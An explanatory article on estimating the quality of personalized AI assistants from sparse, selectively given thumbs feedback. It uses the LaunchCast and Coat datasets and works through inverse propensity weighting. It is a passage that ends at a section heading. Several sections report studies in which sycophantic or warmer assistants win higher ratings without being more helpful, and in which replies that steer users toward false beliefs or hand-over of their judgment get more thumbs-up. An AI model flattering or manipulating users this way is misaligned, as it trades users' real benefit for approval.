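# Evaluating Personalized AI Assistants from Logged Data When Feedback Is Missing Not at Random

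## What interaction logs record and what they leave out

Off-policy evaluation uses data produced under one decision rule to estimate how well another would perform. People use it where a live trial is slow, expensive or ethically awkward, as in medicine, advertising and recommender systems, which pick films, songs or products for each user. Companies that run chat assistants have a similar problem. Suppose a company has built a personalized assistant, which adapts its replies to what it has stored about each user, and wants to know whether it would serve users better than the present one. The company could run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to one of two or more versions, but a test takes time and gives some users a version that may be worse. The company already has months of logs from the present assistant, with an occasional thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and would rather use those.

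### Policies and the logged record

A *policy* is the rule an assistant or recommender uses to choose what to give each user in each situation. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) writes a policy as $\pi(a \mid x)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in context $x$. The paper's running example is a streaming service that fills one prominent slot on its home page. The context is the user and circumstances such as the time of day. The action is the playlist or podcast that goes in the slot, and the reward is 1 if the user streams it and 0 otherwise. For an assistant, the context is the user, the conversation so far and anything in memory, and the action is the whole reply.

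The *value* of a policy is the average satisfaction that users would have if the policy served all of them. Let $Y = 1$ if a reply satisfies the user and $Y = 0$ if it does not, and let $\mu(a,x)$ be the chance that reply $a$ satisfies a user in context $x$. Then

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid X)\,\mu(a,X)\Big].$$

The outer average is over the contexts in which people use the assistant, and the inner sum is over the replies the policy might give. The *logging policy* is the policy that produced the logs, here the current assistant. The *target policy* is the one the company wants to evaluate from those logs, here the personalized assistant. The company wants to know which policy has the higher $V$. Douglas and colleagues classify an A/B test as on-policy evaluation because each version generates its own data.

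The streaming service logs a context, an action and a reward for each recommendation. The reward is never missing, because the user either streams the item or doesn't. An assistant's log needs a fourth entry to show whether the user left feedback. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026), which studies thumbs ratings on language-model replies, separates the user's satisfaction $Y$ from the feedback $F$ and from an indicator $R$, which equals 1 when the user leaves feedback. Each turn is logged as $(X, A, R, F)$, where $X$ is the context, $A$ is the action, and $F$ is blank when $R = 0$. The log never includes $Y$ itself, only the user's report of it, $F$, when there is one.

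Most logged turns have no explicit feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) sampled 372 developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks. They produced about 36,000 turns and clicked a thumb on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. The logs also contained indirect feedback, such as follow-up prompts complaining that a fix didn't work. A language model that classified the tone of such prompts found positive or negative sentiment in roughly 8% of turns.

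In the chat data behind *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of user messages were positive feedback, because people who get what they came for often end the conversation without saying so. People who give up also end the conversation, so the log entry can look the same in both cases. A company could ask for ratings more often, but Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) warn in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that such requests can disrupt the user.

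### What the system chooses and what the user chooses

Two selections determine what the logs contain, and the system makes the first when it picks a reply. The logs then can't record what the user would have thought of a different reply. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (Luo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the fundamental problem of causal inference: in any single case, an analyst can observe only the outcome of the action taken.

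With enough users, the company can partly work around this by comparing similar people who happened to get different replies. That requires *overlap*, the condition that everything the target policy would do had some chance of occurring in the logs. This condition may fail for a personalized assistant. If the logs come from an assistant without memory, for example, that assistant had practically no chance of writing a reply that takes account of the knee injury a user mentioned last month.

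An analyst can check overlap in the data, as Luo and colleagues note, but not the companion assumption that nothing unrecorded influenced both the system's choice and the outcome. A company that evaluates its own assistant is better placed than most to deal with this assumption, because its own software made the choice. If the software picked replies at random with known probabilities, as in the setting Douglas and colleagues study, the assumption holds by construction.

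The user makes the second selection, by reacting or not. For a turn with context $x$, reply $a$ and satisfaction $y$, the chance that the logs end up holding a rating is a product:

$$P(\text{shown and rated} \mid x, a, y) = \pi_{\text{log}}(a \mid x) \times P(R = 1 \mid x, a, y).$$

The first factor is the *exposure propensity*, the probability that the system showed this reply. The company can in principle obtain it from its own system. The second is the *rating propensity*, the probability that a user who saw the reply leaves feedback on it. The company does not set this probability, and it may depend on $y$, which is missing from most rows. Corrections such as inverse propensity scoring, which weights each recorded outcome by one over its probability of being recorded, need both factors. An A/B test controls the exposure propensity but not the rating propensity, since users in both arms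 still decide whether to leave feedback.

Morandi and Viswanathan expect dissatisfied users to click more. If so, the *naive average*, the uncorrected mean of the recorded feedback, estimates satisfaction among the people who react, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R = 1]$, but the company wants $\mathbb{E}[Y]$. They cite a production deployment with a naive quality of 34% and a "recovered" quality of 83%. The 83% comes from the publication that introduced their own correction method, so it is better evidence of how much a correction can change the estimate than of the true quality.

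### A worse policy with better ratings

A bias of this kind can mislead the company even if it only needs to know which version is better, because the bias may not affect both versions equally. The invented numbers below illustrate this. Policy A is the present assistant, and policy B is the personalized one, which also has a warmer tone. Each serves 10,000 users.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
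| Satisfied users | 7,000 | 6,500 |
| Dissatisfied users | 3,000 | 3,500 |
| Satisfied users who react | 5% | 8% |
| Dissatisfied users who react | 15% | 10% |
| Thumbs-up | 350 | 520 |
| Thumbs-down | 450 | 350 |
| Thumbs-up as a share of reactions | 44% | 60% |

B satisfies 500 fewer people, and its approval share is 16 points higher. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in ratios. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down equals the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users, times the ratio of their reaction rates:

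$$\frac{350}{450} = \frac{7000}{3000} \times \frac{5\%}{15\%}, \qquad \frac{520}{350} = \frac{6500}{3500} \times \frac{8\%}{10\%}.$$

From A to B, the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users drops from 2.33 to 1.86, but the ratio of their reaction rates rises from 0.33 to 0.80, which more than offsets the drop. If B had kept A's reaction rates, it would have collected 325 thumbs-up and 525 thumbs-down, a share of 38%. The company would then have ranked the two policies correctly, even though both shares would still have been far too low. The ranking error therefore comes from the change in who reacts. A larger sample would not correct it, because ten million users per policy would give the same 44% and 60%.

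The example makes the company's evaluation easier by assuming that B has served 10,000 people. If the company had logs only from A, it would have no data on B's reaction rates.

It is unclear whether a warmer tone would shift reaction rates like this, because the rates are made up and the nearest experiments test something slightly different. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies, which affirm the user's views, 9% higher than that of the alternatives. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how warm and companionable a language model was and had 2,028 British adults talk to it over four weeks. On 100-point scales, participants rated the warmer versions about 7 points more engaging and 5 points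 more likeable than the colder ones, but no more helpful.

Tone can evidently raise ratings without making an assistant more useful. But participants in these experiments were asked for ratings as part of the study, so the results cannot show whether tone also changes which users choose to rate, the effect that causes the reversal in the table. Kirk and colleagues also randomized whether the model could access each person's earlier chats, and access had no detectable effect on any of the three ratings. If a personalized assistant that is also warmer gets better thumbs ratings, the warmth may be the reason.

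### Three kinds of missing feedback

Statisticians classify gaps in data by their cause. The scheme goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which shows when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps. In the notation above, the classes differ in what the probability of feedback, $P(R = 1)$, depends on.

Feedback is *missing completely at random* if the chance of it being recorded doesn't depend on the user, the reply or the user's satisfaction. This would be the case if every user rated every reply and a storage fault then deleted nine in ten ratings at random. The average of the remaining ratings would still match the average of the full set, apart from sampling noise.

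It is *missing at random* if the chance depends only on things in the record. Say the thumbs buttons are in plain view on a desktop and sit behind a menu on a phone. Phone users then react less, and if they are also harder to please, the naive average comes out too high. But the log includes the device. As long as satisfied and dissatisfied phone users react at the same rate, and likewise on desktops, the company can average within each device and then combine the two in their true proportions. (Usage varies here. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, let the completely-at-random class include dependence on background variables such as the device, while Carpenter and Smuk (2021), in *Missing data*, allow this only for variables that carry no information about the missing values. The device in this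 example does carry some, since phone users are harder to please.)

Feedback is *missing not at random* if the chance of receiving it depends on the user's unrecorded satisfaction, even among users who match on everything recorded. For example, two people on the same kind of phone may ask the same question and get the same reply, but the one who is disappointed is more likely to click. Policies A and B are both of this kind. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a film example in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*. If people rate only the films they enjoy, comedy and horror both get only high ratings, and a recommender may treat the two genres as equally appealing to everyone. They prove that when people drop out partway through, standard off-policy estimates stay unbiased if the data are missing at random and can be biased if they are not.

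The company would therefore like to know which class its own logs belong to. It can rule out the first, missing completely at random. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* describes the usual check, which is to look for recorded variables that predict whether a value is missing. If desktop users react three times as often as phone users, the feedback is not missing completely at random. But the company can't check whether satisfaction predicts giving no feedback, because it has no satisfaction data for users who gave none.

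Policy A's logs contain 350 thumbs-up, 450 thumbs-down and 9,200 silences, and at least two explanations fit these counts exactly. In the table, 7,000 users are satisfied and react at a rate of 5%, while the other 3,000 react at 15%. If feedback is instead missing at random, with 4,375 satisfied users, 5,625 dissatisfied users and a reaction rate of 8% for everyone, the log would still contain 350 thumbs-up and 450 thumbs-down. Policy A's value would then be 44% instead of 70%.

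Molenberghs and colleagues proved that every not-at-random model fitted to a set of observed data has an at-random counterpart that fits the data exactly as well. The two differ only in what they imply about the missing values. An analyst can still test one against the other after assuming a particular mathematical form for the missingness, but the result then depends on that form, which the data can support only for the observed values. Carpenter and Smuk recommend trying several plausible assumptions about the missing values to see how much the conclusion changes. Thumbs counts alone do not determine the quality of the replies, so an estimate also needs knowledge of how people use the buttons, a further variable, or a new source of labels.

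An *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score outputs in place of a person, is a cheap source of labels and could in principle grade every turn that no user rated, but its grades may not match what users wanted. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared replies that a model had revised with and without access to the user's feedback. When the model could not have fixed the fault without the feedback, LLM judges frequently preferred the reply that still had the fault to the corrected one.

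### Satisfaction, later benefit and recorded reaction

So far $Y$ has stood for satisfaction at the moment of the reply. A company might reasonably care more about later benefit, such as whether the code still ran next week or whether the advice left the person better off. In practice, many teams track a third quantity, the recorded reaction, such as the thumbs-up share $P(F = 1 \mid R = 1)$, because it is the only one of the three that the logs contain directly. Policies A and B rank in opposite orders on satisfaction and recorded reaction. Satisfaction can also differ from later benefit, even when every user gives accurate ratings. Nam and colleagues mention the ordinary case of a developer who is pleased with a plausible but subtly wrong answer.

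The better-studied cases involve personal advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood and felt better after each conversation than those with the neutral one, but they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). In a separate study of 500 people who tried all three styles, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant as the one to keep talking to.

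Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, classified more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's assistant Claude by their potential to lead users to believe false things or hand over moral judgments and personal decisions to the assistant. Conversations where this potential was moderate or severe had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. The rate was well below the baseline where the transcript suggested that a user had already acted on Claude's judgment, often with signs of regret. These rates include only users who chose to rate, so differences in who rates could explain part of the pattern. The data also don't show how the same users would have rated a different reply.

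Logs record return visits even when users give no explicit feedback, but these visits may not indicate later benefit. In a four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, the month of use brought no discernible gain in psychosocial health, yet the warmer models increased people's intention to seek out AI companionship in future. The warmer models' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

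## Yahoo! Music listeners rate songs they did not choose

One way to fill gaps in logged feedback is to ask some people to rate things they would normally pass over. Yahoo! did this in 2006 with listeners to LaunchCast, its internet radio service. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) reported the results. It was the first study to test the missing-at-random assumption in recommender systems with data from real users.

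Most recommender research at the time took the assumption for granted. A typical system learned from whatever ratings people had chosen to give, predicted a rating for every song a user hadn't rated, and recommended the songs with the highest predictions.

### Ten songs drawn at random

LaunchCast listeners could give the current song one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what their personal station played. For three weeks in August and September 2006, listeners in the US could join the study by clicking a link in the player, and 35,786 took part. They answered a questionnaire and then rated ten songs. For each song, they saw the title and artist and could play a 30-second clip before rating it. The ten songs were chosen at random from a fixed set of 1,000, which was itself a random sample of the songs that had at least 500 ratings.

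Most of the analysis covers 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs during normal use of the service. Marlin and colleagues therefore had two sets of ratings by the same people from the same catalogue, one for songs the listeners had chosen to rate and one for random songs. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs. Listeners choosing better songs can't fully explain this, because the two rating distributions also differed markedly for individual songs.

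The paper shows the distributions only as charts, but its other figures allow a rough reconstruction. Let $Y$ be the number of stars a listener would give a song, and let $R = 1$ if LaunchCast's database holds that rating. Using 400 of the participants, the researchers estimated

$$\mu_v = P(R = 1 \mid Y = v) = \frac{P(R = 1,\, Y = v)}{P(Y = v)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, $\mu_v / P(R = 1)$ is the share of $v$-star ratings among everyday ratings divided by their share among ratings of the random songs. *Missing Data Problems in Machine Learning*, Marlin's doctoral thesis (2008), gives counts that work out to about 24 everyday ratings per participant, so $P(R = 1)$ is about 2.4%.

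| Listener's opinion | Chance that the database holds the rating | Share among chosen songs relative to random songs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% | about 0.6 times |
| 2 stars | 1.1% | about 0.5 times |
| 3 stars | 2.7% | about 1.1 times |
| 4 stars | 6.3% | about 2.6 times |
| 5 stars | 22.5% | about 9 times |

A five-star opinion was 16 times as likely to be in the database as a one-star opinion.

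### What people heard and what they chose to rate

The database can lack a rating because the listener never heard the song, or because they heard it and didn't rate it. The percentages in the table combine both cases, and not hearing a song can be fairly harmless. Suppose someone gave several country songs one star and their station stopped playing country. The database would then lack many low ratings, but they would be missing at random, because the database contains the ratings that led to the gap. Marlin and colleagues accept that the difference between the two distributions is not conclusive on its own, and also rely on the questionnaire.

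The questionnaire asked how often people rate a song they hear, depending on what they think of it. The share who answered "very often" was 78% for songs they hate, 64% for songs they don't like, 37% for songs they feel neutral about, 73% for songs they like and 94% for songs they love. When the researchers asked directly, 64.85% said that their preferences affect whether they rate a song. In a follow-up paper, *Recommender Systems*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues attribute the lower share for neutral songs to the design of the service. Listeners could control which songs played only by rating them, so they had good reason to rate songs they loved or hated and little reason to rate the rest.

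These listeners reported rating hated songs almost as readily as loved ones. Unless their answers were badly wrong, the sixteenfold gap must come mostly from which songs they heard. The study is therefore of limited use to a company with a chat assistant, which knows which replies its users saw and is mainly unsure who clicks. The LaunchCast evidence on who rates consists of self-reports, from a service that rewarded people for rating by changing what it played. Marlin and colleagues expect the form of the bias to vary with each system's incentives. Its direction may differ too, since high ratings were over-represented in LaunchCast's database, while Morandi and Viswanathan expect thumbs data to over-represent dissatisfied users.

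### Why the usual test misses the error

Researchers usually test a recommender by hiding some of the recorded ratings, training on the rest and checking how well the system predicts the hidden ones. The follow-up paper gives an extreme example of how this can fail, in which a database receives only five-star ratings. A model trained on it will predict five stars for every song. The hidden ratings are also all five stars, so the test measures no error, even if listeners would give every unrated song one star. The test misses the error because selection raises the model's predictions and the hidden ratings by the same amount.

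Marlin and colleagues corrected for the selection by adding a step to a standard model that sorts listeners into a few groups with similar tastes and ignores missing ratings. In the added step, a listener's opinion of $v$ stars is recorded as a rating with probability $\mu_v$. Under the estimates in the table above, each recorded one-star rating represents about 71 one-star opinions, and each recorded five-star rating represents about four five-star opinions. When the researchers trained both models on chosen songs and tested them on random songs, the added step cut the average error from 1.21 stars to 0.71.

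Marlin's thesis repeats the comparison on a slightly different version of the data and tests each model on both kinds of song. It scales errors so that uniform guessing would produce an error of 1 if the true ratings were also uniform.

| Model | Error on chosen songs | Error on random songs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores missing ratings | 0.578 | 0.773 |
| Coin-toss model, trained on chosen songs only | 0.666 | 0.543 |
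| Coin-toss model, with $\mu_v$ estimated from random songs | 0.709 | 0.446 |

The order of the models reverses when they are tested on random songs instead of songs the users chose. A team that tested only on chosen songs would have kept the model that does worst on random ones. Marlin and Zemel (2009) argue in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* that random songs are the fairer test, because a recommender has to pick from items the user has not yet rated.

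The coin-toss model did much worse when it inferred the coin probabilities from ratings of chosen songs alone. It converged on an odd solution in which almost every missing rating was a two. About 4,000 ratings of random songs, ten from each of 400 people, were enough to fix this, even though the training data had roughly 250,000 ratings of chosen songs. Marlin also trained a neural network on both kinds of rating, with separate terms for songs that the listener had and hadn't chosen to rate. Its errors were 0.551 on chosen songs and 0.455 on random ones, so one model can do well on both.

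Much of the improvement on random songs probably comes from lowering all the predictions, since most of those songs got low ratings. The thesis also scores how well each model orders a listener's ten random songs, where 1 is a perfect order. The coin-toss model with the estimated probabilities scored 0.838 and the model that ignores missing ratings scored 0.816, a much smaller gain. The correction therefore matters more to someone who wants to know how satisfied people are than to someone who only needs to decide what to play next. The ranking result should also be read with some caution, because with mostly low-rated songs the test largely measures whether a model can tell bad songs from slightly better ones.

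### What a random sample can establish

Each of the 1,000 songs had the same 1% chance of being among a participant's ten, and all 5,400 people in the released data rated all ten. A plain average of the 54,000 ratings therefore estimates what these listeners think of the whole set of songs, without a model of missingness.

Estimating the value of a particular policy is harder. A recommender that picks one song per listener would pick one of that listener's ten songs about 1% of the time, which leaves 54 usable ratings. Their average is unbiased, but if ratings have a standard deviation of about one star, its standard error is about 0.14 stars, which is too large to distinguish two good recommenders. The prediction error uses all 54,000 ratings, but most of them are for songs that no sensible recommender would play.

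An alternative is to collect ratings of the items that the competing policies would recommend. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) recruited users of the film site MovieLens to judge a pool of films that several algorithms had recommended. Researchers had commonly rejected this approach as too expensive, but the paper concludes that it is feasible. However, a new algorithm may recommend films outside the pool.

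Random exposure requires people to listen to songs they mostly dislike, which is partly why random samples tend to be small. Liu et al. (2023), in *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset*, note that ordinary logs are usually much larger, and that business rules can mean a supposedly random sample is not fully random. A chat assistant also has no catalogue of replies to draw from. A random reply would be useless to almost everyone, so a company could randomize only among replies that make some sense.

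The LaunchCast study chose songs at random, but its participants volunteered by clicking a link, and the analysis kept only those with at least ten ratings from normal use. This excludes people who listen but never rate. Most users in an assistant's logs never give ratings either, so an evaluation would have to follow up with them to include their opinions.

People may also rate songs differently when asked to. Participants had to give a star rating even to dull songs they would normally ignore, possibly without playing the clip. Marlin and colleagues checked about 1,700 cases in which the same person had rated the same song in everyday use and in the study, and the two ratings agreed well. This suggests that requested ratings are reliable for songs people cared enough to rate unprompted. It can't show how reliable they are for songs people would otherwise have left unrated, which are the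 songs the study provides new information about.

### Later datasets and their use in 2025 and 2026

Yahoo! released the ratings to researchers, who call the dataset Yahoo! R3. The Coat dataset, from 2016, copies the design on a smaller scale. As *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) describes it, 290 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated coats they chose themselves and then 16 random ones from a stock of 300. Researchers use the random ratings in both datasets for testing and sometimes to estimate propensities.

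The video dataset KuaiRec contains feedback from 1,411 users on essentially all of 3,327 videos, so testing on it doesn't require sampling videos. Another dataset, KuaiRand, comes from the short-video app Kuaishou, which inserted random videos into its ordinary feed. Both datasets record behaviour such as watching or clicking, so users don't have to decide whether to leave a rating, but behaviour is a less direct sign of satisfaction.

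Recent work still relies on these datasets. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) and *PUID* (2026) test their methods on Yahoo! R3, Coat and KuaiRec, while *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) uses only Yahoo! R3 and Coat. Scores from different papers are hard to compare because the papers use the random ratings differently. *ConAlign* (2026) includes half of them in its training set, while *A Novel Generative Model with Causality Constraint for Mitigating Biases* (2025) trains only on ratings of items users chose and keeps the random ratings for validation and testing. The second setup is harder, and a company that has only its own logs must train the same way.

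In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*, Que, Jin and colleagues (2026) used Coat to score the same recommendation models both on hidden ratings of coats that users chose, as in an ordinary test, and on ratings of randomly assigned coats. For one common measure of the top three recommendations, the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.78, so models that scored higher on the chosen coats tended to score lower on the random ones. Coat is small, but the reversal resembles the one in Marlin's thesis. Que and colleagues left out Yahoo! R3 because it identifies songs only by number, which gives a language model no text to evaluate.

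*A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) uses 2,960 of Coat's ratings of randomly chosen coats, from 200 people, to test how well language models and simpler numerical methods predict a person's ratings from that person's own history. According to the paper, each person's ratings have no usable time order, so the test can't track how an assistant's memory performs as it builds up.

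## Reweighting movie ratings by the chance of being observed

Yahoo! dealt with selection by having listeners rate random songs. An approach that takes less of users' time keeps the ratings people gave unprompted and gives more weight to those that were unlikely to be observed. Survey statisticians had long used such weights, and *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought them to recommender systems. The title compares showing someone a film to giving a patient a drug, since in both cases the analyst sees only the outcome of the treatment given. Much of the later work on biased ratings either uses this method or tries to fix its flaws.

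### Horror lovers and romance lovers

In the paper's example, some users would give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, and others would do the reverse. Everyone would give dramas three stars, but people mostly rate films they like. The table below adds invented numbers for 300 user-film pairs. Predictor 1 predicts four stars when the true rating is five and is right about everything else. Predictor 2 is right about the dramas and the films users like, but predicts five stars for every film they hate.

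| True rating | Pairs | Chance that the data include the rating | Ratings in the data | Error of predictor 1 | Error of predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 100 | 20% | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 stars | 100 | 10% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 star | 100 | 2% | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Over all 300 pairs, predictor 1 is off by 0.33 stars on average and predictor 2 by 1.33. On the 32 ratings in the data, their average errors are 0.63 and 0.25 stars. Predictor 2 is worse overall but looks better on these ratings because all its mistakes are on films that people seldom rate.

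Inverse propensity scoring divides each observed error by the chance of observing it. A one-star rating had a 2% chance of being observed, so each observed one-star rating stands for 50. Predictor 2's two visible errors of four stars then add up to 2 × 4 × 50 = 400, and dividing by 300 gives 1.33, the true figure. The same arithmetic gives 0.33 for predictor 1.

In general, let $d_{ui}$ be whatever the analyst wants to average over all $N$ pairs of user $u$ and item $i$. Let $R_{ui} = 1$ if the data include that rating, and let $p_{ui}$ be the probability of this. The estimator is

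$$\hat{V}_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i}\frac{R_{ui}\,d_{ui}}{p_{ui}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{V}_{\text{IPS}}\big] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i}\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{ui}]}{p_{ui}}\,d_{ui} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i} d_{ui}.$$

The second equation is enough to prove that the estimator is unbiased, since $\mathbb{E}[R_{ui}]$ is $p_{ui}$ by definition. The proof holds even if $p_{ui}$ depends on the rating, as long as the analyst knows $p_{ui}$ and it is never zero. The quantity $d_{ui}$ doesn't have to be an error. If it is the true rating for films a new policy would recommend and zero for the rest, dividing the sum by the number of recommendations instead of $N$ gives the policy's value in stars.

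Real samples are less obliging than the table. Suppose three one-star ratings turn up instead of two. Predictor 2's estimated error jumps from 1.33 to 2.00, because the weights now add up to 350 pairs when there are only 300. The *self-normalized* version divides by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{SNIPS}} = \frac{\sum R_{ui}\,d_{ui}/p_{ui}}{\sum R_{ui}/p_{ui}}.$$

This gives 1.71, which is still too high but closer. Self-normalizing introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. It also makes only the relative sizes of the propensities matter, since any common factor cancels. In the earlier thumbs example, we could correct policy A's score knowing only that dissatisfied users react three times as often as satisfied ones. Counting each of the 350 thumbs-up three times gives 1,050 thumbs-up against 450 thumbs-down, or 70%, which is A's true value.

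### A test with known propensities

Schnabel and colleagues needed a complete set of ratings to check the estimators against known true values. They started with the MovieLens 100K dataset, which has 100,000 ratings of 1,683 films by 944 users, and used a standard model to fill in the missing ratings. The completed ratings were unrealistically high, so they adjusted them to match a more plausible distribution. They then hid all but about 5% of the ratings. Four- and five-star ratings were equally likely to stay visible, and each step down from four stars divided that chance by four, so a one-star rating was 1/64 as likely to stay visible as a five-star one.

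They evaluated five deliberately flawed predictors on 50 such samples. REC_ONES is correct except that it turns some true one-star ratings into fives. REC_FOURS does the same to an equal number of true four-star ratings, a much milder error. ROTATE lowers each rating by one star, except that ones become fives. SKEWED adds noise that is larger for low ratings, and COARSENED predicts only threes and fours. The ranking score in the table is higher when highly rated films are near the top of the list.

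| Predictor | True error (stars) | Reweighted estimate | Naive estimate | True ranking score | Naive ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REC_FOURS | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.173 | 52.0 | 313.5 |
| REC_ONES | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 30.8 | 153.1 |
| SKEWED | 1.306 | 1.304 | 0.912 | 24.6 | 54.9 |
| COARSENED | 1.320 | 1.314 | 0.387 | 46.5 | 293.3 |
| ROTATE | 2.579 | 2.581 | 1.168 | 12.9 | 1.4 |

REC_FOURS is four times as accurate as REC_ONES, but by the naive estimate REC_ONES is the best of the five and about sixteen times as accurate as REC_FOURS. The reweighted estimates are almost exactly right, and the reweighted ranking scores (not in the table) are all within 1% of the true values. Self-normalizing reduced the spread of the error estimates (from 0.031 to 0.012 for ROTATE) but had little effect on the ranking scores.

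The naive ranking scores are far off, by a factor of six for REC_FOURS, but they put the five predictors in the correct order. So selection doesn't always reverse a comparison, and whether it does can depend on the measure. An analyst who has only the biased ratings can't tell whether it has.

The chance of seeing a rating in this experiment depends on the rating itself, so the data are missing not at random. Reweighting still works because the researchers set the probabilities themselves.

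### Estimated propensities on Yahoo! R3 and Coat

With real users, somebody has to estimate the propensities. Schnabel and colleagues used a different method for each of two datasets.

For Yahoo! R3, the LaunchCast data, they assumed that the propensity depends only on the number of stars, and calculated it by Bayes' rule as Marlin and colleagues had. That requires the distribution of ratings among songs people did not choose, so they estimated it from 5% of the random-song ratings and kept the other 95% for testing. They trained a recommender on the chosen songs, weighting each rating by its inverse propensity. The mean squared error on random songs fell from 1.891 without the weights to 0.989 with them.

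Schnabel and colleagues collected the Coat dataset for this paper. Each worker browsed a simple online shop for the coat they would most like to buy, then rated 24 coats of their choice from those they had looked at. The researchers estimated propensities without random ratings, using logistic regression on recorded features such as the worker's gender, age group and interest in fashion, and the coat's type, colour and whether the shop promoted it. The error fell from 1.202 to 1.093. The smaller gain is probably due in part to Coat having less bias to remove. Saito (2019), in *Offline Recommender Learning Meets Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, gives average ratings of 2.61 for chosen coats and 2.23 for random ones, against 2.89 and 1.82 for the songs.

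Both results concern how well a trained recommender predicts ratings. Neither shows whether a reweighted estimate of a policy's value is accurate, which is what a company with an assistant would want to know. The Yahoo! method cannot add anything to an estimate of average satisfaction. Its weights make the share of each star rating match the random sample, so the weighted average of the logged ratings equals the average of the random sample. The logs help only with finer questions, such as which users like which songs.

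The selection in Coat also differs from that in an assistant's logs, because the workers chose which coats to look at but had to give ratings.

Schnabel and colleagues also tested how inaccurate the propensity estimates could be before reweighting stopped helping. On the MovieLens data, they estimated the propensities from smaller and smaller random samples, and reweighting never did worse than the naive average. This result is more reassuring about noise in the estimates than about a wrong propensity model, because both the true and estimated propensities in that experiment depended only on the star rating.

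### Small propensities and clipping

Even a correct propensity makes the estimate noisy if it is very small. If the estimate uses the true propensity $p$, one pair contributes a variance of $d^2(1-p)/p$ to the sum. The multiplier $(1-p)/p$ is 4 when the chance of a rating is 20%, and 49 when it is 2%. At 0.6%, the share of turns with a thumbs click in the Google coding logs, the multiplier is about 166.

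An evaluation of a new assistant needs a second weight as well, for the replies. With $n$ logged turns and the notation used earlier for assistants, the estimator becomes

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(A_j \mid X_j)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(A_j \mid X_j)}\cdot\frac{R_j\,F_j}{P(R_j = 1 \mid X_j, A_j, Y_j)}.$$

Suppose the personalized assistant would always give a reply that the old assistant gave 1% of the time, and 0.6% of users rate it. Each thumbs-up on that reply then gets a weight of nearly 17,000, so a few clicks could determine the result.

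The usual remedy is *clipping*, which raises every propensity below a chosen floor to that floor. In the film example, raising the 2% to 5% means that each one-star rating stands for 20 opinions instead of 50. Predictor 2's estimated error then averages 0.53 instead of the true 1.33, but its standard deviation across samples falls from 0.93 to 0.37. Counting both bias and spread, clipping slightly reduces the estimate's typical error, from 0.93 to 0.88. With 30,000 pairs instead of 300, the typical error without clipping would drop to 0.09, while the clipped estimate would still average 0.80 too low. Clipping is thus better suited to small samples, and the floor should be lowered as the data grow.

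In the example, clipping biases the estimate back towards the naive one. The films people dislike have the smallest propensities, so clipping reduces the extra weight given to their low ratings.

Rough propensities did better than true ones for the same reason in a simulation by Takahashi, Maru and Shoji (2025), reported in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards*. The simulation used 1,000 logged lists of five recommendations, in which rewards lower down the list were more likely to be missing. Their estimator multiplies a weight for the policy by a weight for the missing rewards. With the true probabilities, it was unbiased but varied widely. With a crude average rate for each position in the list, it had the lowest total error of the methods tried, and under the strongest bias its mean squared error was about 88% lower than that of an estimator that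 ignored the missing rewards. Despite the paper's title, the simulated rewards are missing at random in the terms used here, because the chance of observing a reward depends on the context and position and not on the reward itself.

### Combining predictions with weights

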